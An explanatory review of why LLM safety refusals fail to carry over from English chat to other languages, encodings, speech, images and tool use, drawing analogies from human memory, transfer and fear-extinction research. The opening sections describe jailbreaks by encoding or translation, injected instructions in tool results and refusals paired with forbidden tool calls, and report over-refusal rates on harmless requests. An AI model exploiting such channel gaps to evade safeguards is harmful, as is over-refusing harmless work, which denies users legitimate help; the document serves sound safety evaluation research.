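# Why safety behaviours trained in one input channel fail to carry over to others

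## Safety training, input channels and how carryover is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse many harmful requests because their developers train them to. Most of this safety training uses written conversations, largely in English. But people now also speak to these models, send them pictures, write to them in Latvian or Telugu, and let them operate other software, which returns text to the model. An input channel is the form in which content reaches a model, and typed text in each language counts as a separate channel. A behaviour carries over when it appears in a channel where nobody trained it, and refusals carry over unevenly.

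Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give a mild example in *Jailbroken*. They asked Anthropic's Claude v1.3 what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign, and it refused to answer. When they sent the same question in another written encoding that the model could decode, it answered. Translating a request into another language can have the same effect. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) put 200 harmful requests in English to Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, and got no unsafe answers. Translated variants of those requests, in about 60 languages, drew unsafe answers 13.7% of the time.

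### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists web documents, code, images and, for some model sizes, audio in the pretraining data for Gemma 4, a family of downloadable models. A model at this stage can continue a text on almost any subject, including dangerous ones. Refusing takes further training, because the ability to refuse is not innate, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026).

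That further training usually starts with supervised examples. Developers pair each request with a good reply, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer otherwise, and adjust the model to make that reply more probable. Preference training often comes next, using a better and a worse reply to the same request. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built more than 4,000 such pairs for each of 12 European languages, always with a refusal as the better reply and a harmful answer as the worse. They used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

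Every stage of training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on particular inputs. This does not install a rule that the model applies everywhere, so one has to test how far the effect extends to other inputs.

The inputs used in safety training are mostly English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey by Paul Röttger and others, which found that 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens outside English, and where it does, it covers a handful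 of languages with plenty of text. Most methods also need large annotated datasets. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* that most of the world's languages have no such datasets.

Neglect is part of the explanation, but the data is also hard to make. Neuwinger and colleagues note that native speakers willing to write harmful prompts are expensive and slow to recruit, and that machine translation keeps the English names and settings. Language models often refuse to translate or invent harmful prompts, so existing safety training makes it harder to produce data for more. Unsafe images are harder to collect than unsafe sentences, so models that accept images tend to rely on the safety training of the language model inside them, with little dedicated training of their own. Speech data requires people to say harmful things aloud. Savoldi,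 Papi and colleagues (2026), in *RedVox*, recruited 52 researchers to record such requests for a test set, and only half of them agreed to the public release of their recordings.

Tools were also a late addition to safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. A tool call is a structured command a model uses to act on outside software.

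### How each channel reaches the model

A language model works on sequences of vectors (lists of numbers). Whatever a user types, says or shows must be converted into such a sequence, and the conversion method differs considerably between input channels.

Typed text passes through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into pieces (tokens) from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one vector for each token. Gemma 4's vocabulary has 262,000 entries. Tokenizers of this kind give separate entries to strings that were common in the text developers used to build the vocabulary. A frequent English word is usually a single token. A word in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training) more often breaks into several fragments, or in the worst case into single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An Amharic letter takes three bytes, so a five-letter Amharic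 word could in principle become fifteen tokens. The model then has to combine more pieces to represent the word's meaning, and it has had less training on those pieces.

D'Incà and colleagues describe the usual design for image input as a vision encoder, followed by a projector and then the language model. The encoder is a separate network that turns the picture into vectors. In most Gemma 4 models, it cuts the picture into squares 16 pixels wide and passes on at most 1,120 vectors per image. The projector maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for text tokens, where they join the user's typed words in one sequence. The mapped vectors need not match any entry in the vocabulary. A photograph of a sentence can therefore give the model quite different input from the same sentence typed, even if a person would read the two the same way.

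A language model can receive speech as a transcript or as audio. In a pipeline, a speech recogniser writes the transcript and the model receives ordinary text, so whatever it learned about refusing text requests still applies, apart from recognition errors. However, the model loses the speaker's tone of voice, and the user waits longer. Newer models take audio directly, often through encoders adapted from earlier systems. Qwen 2.5 Omni, according to *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), uses a modified encoder from Whisper, a speech recognition system. The smallest Gemma 4 models feed sound through an encoder in slices of 40 milliseconds. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder. It projects the 640 raw measurements in each slice directly into the language model's embedding space, so a six-second request arrives as 150 vectors, without being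 transcribed.

When a model issues a tool call, outside software runs it, and the surrounding program pastes the result into the context, the running text that the model takes as input for its next step. This tool result is usually plain text and goes through the same tokenizer as a typed message. Only special markers around it, and the model's training on what those markers mean, separate it from the user's own words. The encoding is therefore familiar, but an instruction may appear in an unfamiliar position, such as inside a web page that the model was only supposed to summarise. Tool use also changes the output. In an agentic task, where a model takes a series of actions with tools instead of only replying to a user, the model might produce a harmful command, and learning to write "I can't help with that" does not necessarily teach it to withhold that command.

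### Capabilities that spread further than refusals

In 2023, Wei and colleagues named the general problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training, so a model acquires many abilities that safety training doesn't cover. The model can therefore understand an input that falls outside the range in which it learned to refuse, and it then responds competently but without caution.

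They offered this as a hypothesis and supported it by constructing inputs on which it predicted safety training would fail, and the leading models of the time did fail on them. They also argued that making models larger would not help by itself and might make things worse, because the models' range of abilities would grow while the safety data stayed the same. That second claim has held up less well for languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to the requests Olmo had failed on only 0.5% of the time in English and 0.4% in translation. The mismatch results from what developers train on, and some of them have evidently removed much of it.

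The hypothesis also implies that safety failures should be most common in channels where the model understands the input well but has had little safety training. If the model barely understands the input, its response is more likely to be useless than dangerous.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports an experiment that may help explain why safety in particular lags. Student models learned to copy either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in simulated quadcopter flight and in office work by language-model agents. They copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks the students of the safe teacher matched it considerably less well than the students of the unsafe teacher matched theirs. The experiment tested new tasks, not new channels, but it suggests that cautious behaviour may be harder to extend than incautious behaviour, even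 when a model has learned both equally well.

Researchers can also look for the mismatch inside the model. As a model processes a request it computes activations, long vectors of intermediate results, at each of its layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these activations for requests that models refuse and requests that they answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

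$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x)$$

Here $R$ is a set of refused requests, $A$ a set of answered ones, and $h(x)$ the activation vector for request $x$ at a chosen layer and position. Arditi and colleagues instead averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, regardless of how the model responded. D'Incà and colleagues later kept only the requests that the model refused or accepted. The two approaches differ little for models that refuse nearly everything harmful, as these did. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer and for several positions after the instruction, and kept the one that most influenced refusal. They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they examined.

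Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) over refused requests and (1, 2) over answered ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0), so only the first number would matter. If a typed request gives (4.6, 2) and a recording of the same request gives (1.3, 9), the rest of the network receives a first number typical of answered requests when it processes the recording, even if the model has interpreted every word correctly. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the comparison works the same way. It can help distinguish a model that failed to detect harm from one that detected it and complied anyway.

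A single direction probably doesn't fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although the directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability or information. A direction extracted from one kind of English request may therefore miss part of how a model refuses another kind, even when the input channel stays the same.

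### The carryover failure rate

Behaviour is easier to measure than activations. The usual approach is to write matched requests, which put the same request in two or more channels, then compare the answers and compute a carryover failure rate.

$$\text{carryover failure rate} = \frac{\text{requests refused in text and answered or acted on unsafely in the other channel}}{\text{requests refused in text}}$$

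In a hypothetical test of 200 harmful requests, a model refuses 150 in text. When testers play it recordings of those 150, it answers 60 unsafely, so the carryover failure rate from text to speech is 60/150, or 40%. The rate excludes the 50 requests that the model answered in text, because there was no refusal to carry over.

A simpler method would be to subtract one refusal rate from the other, and published results often allow nothing else. But the subtraction does count those 50 requests, and it lets gains on them cancel losses elsewhere. Assume that the model refused the remaining 90 recordings. The text refusal rate is 75%, and the difference then depends entirely on what happens to the 50:

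| Of the 50 requests answered in text, number refused in speech | Refusal rate in speech | Drop from text | Carryover failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30 points | 40% |
| 30 | 60% | 15 points | 40% |
| 50 | 70% | 5 points | 40% |

In the last row, four in ten of the trained refusals are lost when the request is spoken, but a reader who saw only the two refusal rates would conclude that speech makes little difference.

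In real results, subtracting one refusal rate from the other can even make audio look safer than text. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a test of speech models, Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests in English text and 92.1% in clean audio. But it did not refuse the other 7.9% of spoken requests, and if both figures cover the same requests, it could have refused none, some or all of those in text. The carryover failure rate, which is the share of requests refused in text that the model did not refuse in audio, could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Calculating it requires results for each request. *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses a conditional measure of this kind for models that refuse in words while making a forbidden tool call.

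The carryover failure rate has two weaknesses. It doesn't show when a model refuses almost nothing in text, so readers also need the text refusal rate. It also counts random variation in a model's responses as carryover failure. A model that refuses each request nine times in ten, in every channel, would have a carryover failure rate of 10% even between two text runs. Testers can repeat the text run to measure this effect, or remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most probable next token, as Neuwinger and colleagues did.

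### What can distort a comparison

Poor comprehension makes a channel look safer than it is. If a model mishears a request for a weapon and replies about something else, it has done no harm, but it has not refused either. Savoldi and colleagues call such answers safe by accident. To account for them, they had answers judged once for harm and once for whether they addressed the request. In the invented test above, suppose the model misunderstood 30 of the 90 recordings that drew no unsafe answer. The failure rate would then be 60 out of 120 understood requests, or 50%, instead of 40%. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) adjusts its refusal rates for comprehension. Rare languages raise the same difficulty. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) reports that free-form writing in them is so erratic that grammatical failures get mixed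 up with the safety result.

Models understand fully spoken instructions less well than typed ones, so Savoldi and colleagues had participants speak the harmful content but type a short follow-up question. Their spoken requests therefore differ from the typed ones in layout as well as in sound. As a partial check, they also paired the typed requests with silence or background noise, which separates the effect of attaching any audio from the effect of speaking the harmful words.

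Bad translation can bias the result in either direction. If it makes a harmful request innocent, a helpful answer is not a safety failure. If it garbles the request, the model may not understand it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work showing that harms with several components often change meaning in translation. Even a fluent translation may lose what made the request harmful in its original setting. In a small study, Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts who spoke the languages to check their prompts, and the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. That is good agreement, but the remaining 9% is not negligible next to an unsafe-answer rate of 13.7%.

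The Olmo comparison changes the wording of requests as well as their language, because Neuwinger and colleagues built their variants by removing the harmful terms from each request, translating the remaining frame and filling the gaps with new terms. They also tested paraphrases within each language. On one of their two sets of requests, the paraphrases raised the rate of unsafe answers for all seven models compared, by up to 3.7 points, but on the other set they did not. A gap of two or three points between languages could therefore come from differences in phrasing, though Olmo's gap is too large for that to be the likely explanation.

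Researchers then need a way to decide which answers count as refusals. The crudest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the rest of the answer is coherent or harmful, and they added a second model to check for harm. Stock phrases also differ between languages, so *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) derived a separate list of typical opening words for each language. Most recent studies use a language model as the judge. Savoldi and colleagues compared their model's judgements with human labels on 250 answers. Agreement on whether an answer was safe was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 between two human annotators.

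Such checks do not transfer automatically to other languages. Frontier Model Forum describes joint testing led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. Model judges diverged materially from human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Judge errors distort a comparison more when they occur mainly in one channel than when they are equally common in both. If all 150 refusals carried over and the judge misread a tenth of them as compliance, the measured failure rate would be 10% even though the true rate was zero. Commercial products may also have separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, and an outside tester cannot easily tell whether the model or the filter failed.

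Finally, a test that contains only harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so a model can score perfectly on it by refusing everything. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of the English, translated and culturally adapted requests in the two main test sets of Neuwinger and colleagues. It also refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests with the same phrasing. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the experts who reviewed the prompts accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels. But a low carryover failure rate means little without the same model's refusal rate on harmless requests in the same channel.

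## Human memory and problem solving tied to the setting of learning

People also learn things in one setting and fail to use them in another. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, and their experiments help to separate two failures that look alike. A person may never have learned anything that applies in the new setting, or may have learned it and not think of it there. A reminder can help only in the second case, so testing whether one helps can distinguish the two failures, in AI models as well as in people.

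### Words learned on land and under water

The most famous experiment on memory and place used divers. Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, played lists of 36 unrelated words to members of a university diving club, mostly at open-water sites near Oban in Scotland. The divers heard each list either at the water's edge or about 20 feet down. Four minutes later they wrote down what they could remember, in the same place or in the other one. Each of the 16 divers in the final design went through all four combinations, on separate days. They recalled, on average, this many words:

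| | Recalled on land | Recalled under water |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned under water | 8.4 | 11.4 |

The divers recalled about a third fewer words when they learned and recalled them in different places. Neither environment was reliably worse overall for learning or for recall, so the water itself did not explain the drop. Climbing in or out of the water might have disrupted their memory, so Godden and Baddeley ran a second experiment with 16 other divers, who learned and recalled words on land. In one condition, the divers swam and dived in between. They recalled 8.7 words with the dive and 8.4 without it.

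In *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory on land and underwater*, Murre (2021) repeated the experiment with 16 divers and found no advantage to recalling words where they were learned. When the divers had learned words under water, they even recalled them better on land. Murre (2022) corrected the statistical analysis, which strengthened the conclusion.

The two experiments differed in ways that could have affected their results. Murre used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which differs less from dry land than the cold sea off Scotland does. His divers did all four conditions in about an hour and a half, so earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. A television crew also filmed them. In the matching conditions, the divers left the learning environment and came back before the test.

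Murre calculated that 16 divers would almost certainly have revealed an effect as large as the original one. But most context effects are much smaller. A 2001 meta-analysis by Steven Smith and Edward Vela pooled the earlier experiments and found a mean effect of d = 0.28, as reported in *Effects of similarity on environmental context cueing* (Smith, Handy and colleagues, 2014). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A d of 0.28 means that an average person tested in the original setting does better than about 61% of people tested elsewhere, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Sixteen divers would detect an effect of that size perhaps one time in five. So the failed replication is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but only weak evidence against a small one. A newer meta-analysis, *Context reinstatement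 effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026), covered 33 studies with 2,177 people and found an effect of 0.32 on a nearly identical measure.

The effect also varies a lot around the average. Smith and colleagues point to several studies in which students did no worse when they sat exams away from their usual classroom. In their own experiment, however, the setting mattered a great deal. They showed 99 students 30 words, each over a different five-second video of an everyday scene, and then replayed some of the scenes during the memory test. The students recalled words best when they saw the original clip again, somewhat less well when they saw a new clip of the same place, and worst when the clip was unrelated. Each scene was paired with a single word, and the students had few other cues. In a classroom exam, the question itself is a cue for the answer, so the room adds little.

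The findings on divers are therefore weak grounds for expecting AI behaviour to fail in every new input channel. A plainly stated harmful purpose is a strong cue for refusal, and the channel may matter little if the model detects it.

### Transfer through identical elements

People in memory experiments usually have to reproduce what they learned, whereas transfer means using something learned on one task to do another. Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested whether practice at one task improved performance on closely related ones. Six participants estimated areas between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. Practice made them much more accurate on the shapes they had trained on, but they generally improved less on other shapes.

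Woodworth and Thorndike described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations" and concluded that practice on one task carries over to another only where the two share identical elements. For example, a participant who had learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like could judge a triangle's area by comparing it with that rectangle. Another, who had noticed that he tended to guess too low, could correct for that with any shape.

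The account is difficult to apply because nobody can list the elements of a mental task in advance. If two tasks show transfer, researchers can always find something the tasks have in common afterwards. Language models are a little easier to examine. The refusal direction is a candidate for a shared element, and researchers can measure whether spoken and typed requests both produce it.

### A solution people knew but did not use

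Even when two problems share an element, people may fail to notice it. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor cannot operate on a stomach tumour and must destroy it with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weak rays will harm neither. The doctor can aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour, but few people think of this. In one group of 50 students who had no help, four did.

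Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads at the same time. When students could reread this story and knew that it might help, 76% produced at least part of the ray solution.

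Gick and Holyoak then hid the connection by having 27 students memorise three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, as if for a memory test. After a short break, the students received the medical problem. For 12 of them, the instructions added that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, and 11 of those 12 (92%) solved the problem. Of the 15 who were not told this, three (20%) solved it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so possibly only one of the 15 made the connection unaided.

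Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 points. The extra sentence gave students a reason to search their memory, but it could hardly have supplied the solution, since it did not identify the story or explain how it applied. Students who were not given the sentence had the same knowledge but did not retrieve it. Bauernschmidt later replicated the advantage of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and compared the process to remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment.

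Another experiment by Gick and Holyoak comes closer to separating missing knowledge from failed retrieval. Two groups memorised only the fortress story, one before seeing the medical problem and the other after a first attempt at it. A third group attempted the problem and then memorised an irrelevant story. The experimenters eventually told everyone who had not solved the problem to try using the story.

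| Story memorised | People | Solved before the hint | Solved after the hint | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress, before the problem | 17 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Fortress, after a first attempt | 20 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Irrelevant story | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The hint helped only people who had a relevant story to retrieve. Of the 21 who knew the fortress story and were still stuck, 12 found the solution after the hint, while none of the nine with the irrelevant story did. The groups are small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide.

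Nine people with the fortress story never found the solution. One reason may be that a story is harder to use when it matches the problem less closely. In an earlier experiment, students were told to use a story, and 76% of those given the fortress version reached the ray solution, compared with 49% of those given a version in which the general used the same tactic on a different problem, involving a parade. Using knowledge in a new case takes some work even after a person has remembered it.

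Gick and Holyoak suggest that few people noticed the connection unaided because memorising a story for a recall test draws attention to its wording and details, which makes the memory poorly suited to a later search for a general plan. Surface similarity also seems to matter. Novices in subjects such as statistics and programming often use a worked example to solve another problem, but Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that this happens much less often when the two problems come from different subjects and look unalike. The fortress and the tumour have little in common on the surface. A harmful request that is typed and then spoken also differs greatly on the surface, at least in the form in which a model first receives it, even though its meaning is the same.

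### Several kinds of distance

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people transfer what they learn, partly because they have meant different things by "transfer". In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed a taxonomy that replaced the single distinction between near and far transfer with several dimensions. Three concern content: what kind of skill a person learned, how the tester measures a change in performance, and whether the person must recall the skill unprompted, recognise that it applies, or only carry it out. The hint in the fortress experiments changed the last of these.

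The other six dimensions concern context: the subject area, the physical place, the time elapsed, the task's apparent purpose, whether other people take part, and modality, which is the form in which material arrives or the person responds. An oral exam on something a student has read involves a moderate change of modality, while going from a lecture about wine to tasting wine involves a larger one.

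Under this scheme, Godden and Baddeley changed the physical place and little else. Gick and Holyoak changed the subject area from warfare to medicine and the apparent purpose from memorising to problem solving, but their participants used written booklets throughout a single session. Neither experiment tested modality, so both are indirect evidence about speech and images. It would be a mistake to use percentages from the fortress results as estimates for spoken requests.

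The dimensions are still useful for models because new channels differ from chat in more than one way. Recording a typed request as speech mainly changes the modality, while tool use mainly changes the apparent purpose from answering a person to finishing a job. If a model refuses a harmful request in a recording but carries it out with tools, training it on more recordings would probably not help.

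### Varied practice and its price

If people tie what they learn to incidental features of one example or setting, varying those features during learning should loosen the tie. Fairly good evidence supports this. *Where and How to Learn* (Imundo, 2020) cites a 1978 experiment by Steven Smith and others in which people studied a word list twice and recalled more of it if the two sessions were in different rooms. That contradicts the popular advice to study in the same place every day.

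In problem solving, the benefit of varied examples seems to depend on how people use them. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested whether people transfer a solution more readily after drawing a schema, a general description of the problem and its solution, from concrete stories. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing similar examples during learning as the best-established way to promote such transfer. When a learner compares the fortress story with a second story that uses the same plan, they discard the mines and roads and keep the idea of converging forces. Reading the stories one at a time gives the learner less reason to separate the plan from such details.

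In 2022, Limor Raviv, Gary Lupyan and Shawn Green reviewed research on variability in many kinds of learning, including language and motor skills. More varied training often slows learning at first but later improves performance on new cases. They distinguished four kinds of variability: the number of examples, how much the examples differ, the range of settings in which they appear, and the order of practice. These can have different effects, so recommending "more varied data" is imprecise.

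The weaker early results of varied practice can mislead anyone who evaluates training only on familiar material. A learner with uniform practice may do better at the end of a session but worse a week later in another place. Similarly, a developer who compared two safety-training methods only on typed English requests could choose the one that carries over less well. The size of this effect in language models has to be measured directly because human studies cannot establish it.

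### The reminder prediction

The hint experiments give a prediction that researchers can test on models. If a model has learned to refuse a kind of request but the new channel does not trigger the refusal, a short reminder should restore much of it. The same reminder should do little if the model never learned the behaviour in a form that applies to the new channel. "Retrieval" is a loose term here, since a model does not search a store of remembered lessons as a person might. The prediction assumes only that training has produced a behaviour that some inputs trigger and others do not.

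Some evidence from human memory suggests that a reminder of the setting can substitute for being there. Fernández and Alonso (2001), in *The relative value of environmental context reinstatement in free recall*, found that older people recalled more words in the room where they had learned them, and that being told to imagine that room also helped them. Younger people showed neither effect. This age difference may not be general, since the 2026 meta-analysis found that the benefit of a matching context did not differ by age.

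Gick and Holyoak's hint did not contain the solution, but a prompt that lists forbidden actions and tells the model to refuse them does. A model with no safety training might comply with such a prompt simply because it follows instructions. Safety prompts for tool-using models are often closer to this kind of prompt than to the hint, so an improvement under one does not by itself prove that the model had already learned the behaviour.

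A better test would give both the safety-trained model and the same model without that training a brief, general reminder to consider whether a request is safe. The second model is the control, like the people who had memorised the irrelevant story. If both improve equally, the reminder is acting as a new instruction. If only the safety-trained model improves, and it does not start refusing harmless requests, failed retrieval becomes the more likely explanation. As in any comparison between channels, the test must also check that the model understood the request.

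## Extinguished fear that returns in a new place

Safety training has to hold back tendencies that a language model learned in pretraining, whereas the students who overlooked the fortress story had no older habit to overcome. The extinction of fear is a similar case that psychologists have studied in detail, and the extinguished fear often returns when the surroundings change.

### Conditioning, extinction and renewal

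In fear conditioning, an experimenter pairs a harmless signal, such as a tone, with something unpleasant, usually a mild electric shock. Mice soon freeze when they hear the tone alone, so researchers can measure their fear by how long they stay still. In extinction, the experimenter keeps playing the tone without the shock, and the freezing declines. Exposure therapy relies on the same process. For example, a person with a phobia of dogs repeatedly meets dogs that do not bite.

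Extinguished fear can return without any new pairing of tone and shock, which suggests that the animal has not unlearned the link between them. Sometimes the fear returns after time passes or after a few shocks without the tone. It can also return when the animal hears the tone in a different place, which is called renewal.

Experimenters test for renewal by moving animals between contexts, which they label with letters. A context here is the background of a session, such as the size of the box, its smell, its lighting and its floor. The ABA design has three steps:

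1. In context A, the animal hears the tone and receives shocks.
2. In context B, it hears the tone without shocks until its fear subsides.
3. Back in context A, it hears the tone again, still without shocks.

If the animal then shows more fear than control animals that spent all three steps in one context, its fear has renewed. Context A might remind the animal of shocks, so the ABC design holds the test in a third context, where the animal has never heard the tone or received a shock. Fear often returns there too, but less strongly. *Renewal in human fear conditioning* (2024), a meta-analysis of 23 studies, found that the ABA design was the most effective at bringing fear back.

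The difference between the designs matters because a new input channel usually resembles context C, a wholly new context, where renewal can be hard to detect. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats learned that a signal meant sugar and went to the port that delivered it. After extinction, the signal prompted an average of 2.9 extra visits in the extinction context, 7.5 in a new context and 12 in the original one. The average in the new context did not differ reliably from either of the other two.

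People also show renewal. Leer, Haesen and Vervliet (2018), in *Beyond Extinction*, taught volunteers that one of two pictures predicted an electric shock. In the 21 people who had standard extinction in another context, the expectation of a shock returned when they were back in the original context. The effect was large, with an average change of 1.09 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. However, *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* describes a group whose expectation of a shock returned after standard extinction but whose skin responses, a measure of sweating, did not.

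### A second memory that depends on its context

The psychologist Mark Bouton explained renewal by proposing that extinction leaves the fear memory intact and adds a second, inhibitory memory that nothing bad follows the tone. The tone then has two meanings, and the context determines which one the animal retrieves. *Multiple extinction contexts modulate the neural correlates of context-dependent extinction learning* (Hermann, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes fear as depending on the relative activity of the two memories. The inhibitory memory depends more on the place where the animal formed it than the fear memory does. The fear memory therefore tends to prevail in a new place, according to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*.

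*Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect* (Lissek, Klass and Tegenthoff, 2020) describes one proposal for why the later memory may depend more on context, based on attention. At first the tone always means shock, so the surroundings add no useful information. When the tone's meaning changes, the animal begins to attend to the surroundings, and whatever it learns from then on becomes specific to them. If this is right, safety training is tied to its context largely because it comes second.

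Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show that a standard learning rule also produces renewal, provided that it treats the context as a cue. Each cue $i$ has an association strength $w_i$ with the shock. The expected shock $\hat{y}$ is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and it cannot fall below zero. After each event, every cue present changes in proportion to the surprise:

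$$\hat{y} = \max\Big(\sum_i w_i,\ 0\Big), \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \lambda\,(y - \hat{y})$$

Here $y$ is 1 if a shock occurs and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose conditioning leaves the tone with a strength of 0.8 and context A with 0.2. Context B starts at zero, so when the tone first sounds there, the animal expects 0.8 of a shock and gets none. The tone and context B then lose strength by equal amounts until the expectation reaches zero. The tone now has 0.4, half its original strength, and context B has −0.4. Learning stops because the absence of a shock no longer surprises the animal. Context B has become a safety signal that protects the remaining fear from extinction. In a new context C, which has a strength of zero, the tone produces an expectation of 0.4. In context A, the tone and context together produce 0.6, which matches the finding that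 ABA renewal is stronger than ABC renewal.

This rule does not need a separate inhibitory memory for each signal, but one experiment that Paskewitz and colleagues discuss suggests it is incomplete. The experimenters extinguished fear of a different signal in each of two contexts, then swapped the signals for some of the animals. Both contexts were equally safe, yet more fear returned when the signals were swapped. The context must therefore also affect what a particular signal means, as Bouton proposed.

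### Renewal in tasks without fear

Renewal also occurs when people only have to make predictions. In the task Lissek and colleagues used, a participant plays a doctor and predicts which foods will give a patient a stomach ache. The participant learns that a fruit causes an ache in one restaurant, then that it no longer does so in another. Finally, the fruit appears in the first restaurant again, without feedback. A participant who goes back to predicting an ache shows renewal. This need not be a mistake, since the fruit did cause an ache in that restaurant and the participant has seen no evidence that it stopped doing so there.

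According to Lissek and colleagues, typically only 45% to 65% of participants in such tasks show renewal. The share was slightly lower in *The GABAergic system in prefrontal cortex and hippocampus modulates context-related extinction learning*, where 11 of 27 people who took a placebo (41%) showed it, and those 11 reverted on an average of only 27% of the relevant trials. The tendency seems fairly stable in each person. In an earlier sample cited by Lissek and colleagues, 47 people did the task twice, a week apart, and 64% showed renewal both times while 23% showed it neither time.

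Language models have no fear, so these tasks are probably a better comparison than shock experiments. But the percentages don't show how often a refusal will fail in a new channel, because they are shares of people who revert on some trials, while a carryover failure rate is a share of requests.

### What counts as a context

Most definitions treat context as the broad, lasting background to an event. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, tested this with seven pigeons in a cross-shaped arena. Each arm had its own coloured lighting and a large landmark. The birds earned food by pecking the correct image on a small touchscreen with its own background colour. The experimenters changed both the arm and the screen colour for extinction, then restored only one of them for the final test.

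When the screen colour stayed on while the bird made its choice, it had a stronger effect on the pecking than returning to the original arm did. If context were simply the background, the return to the original arm should have revived the pecking most. Because the timing of the colour was crucial, Peschken and colleagues concluded that animals learn which features serve as context.

Lissek and colleagues also made the context more noticeable by showing the restaurant alone for three seconds before each food appeared. This raised renewal in about a third of participants. The others showed renewal in both versions of the task or in neither.

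For a language model, the relevant context may therefore be narrower than the input channel. Suppose a developer translates its safety examples into ten languages but presents them all as short user questions in a chat. If refusal has come to depend on the chat layout, the added languages may do little to make the model refuse a harmful instruction in the middle of an agentic task.

### Extinction in several contexts

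In 1991 Bouton suggested that extinction in several contexts might carry over better to new ones. *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating* (Hammerman, Penna and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in two strains of mice. All the mice heard 12 tones without shocks on each of three days. One group stayed in the same context throughout, and the other had a different context each day. By the third day, the mice with three contexts froze less. Novelty alone does not explain this, because mice that had already explored the three contexts gained a similar advantage.

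The later tests, on the more stress-prone strain, gave a mixed picture:

| Where or when the mice heard the tone | Effect of three extinction contexts compared with one |
|---|---|
| New contexts, after 2 days | Less freezing |
| The same new contexts, after 30 days | No difference |
| A familiar extinction context after 2 days, then a new one after 30 days | Less freezing across the two tests |
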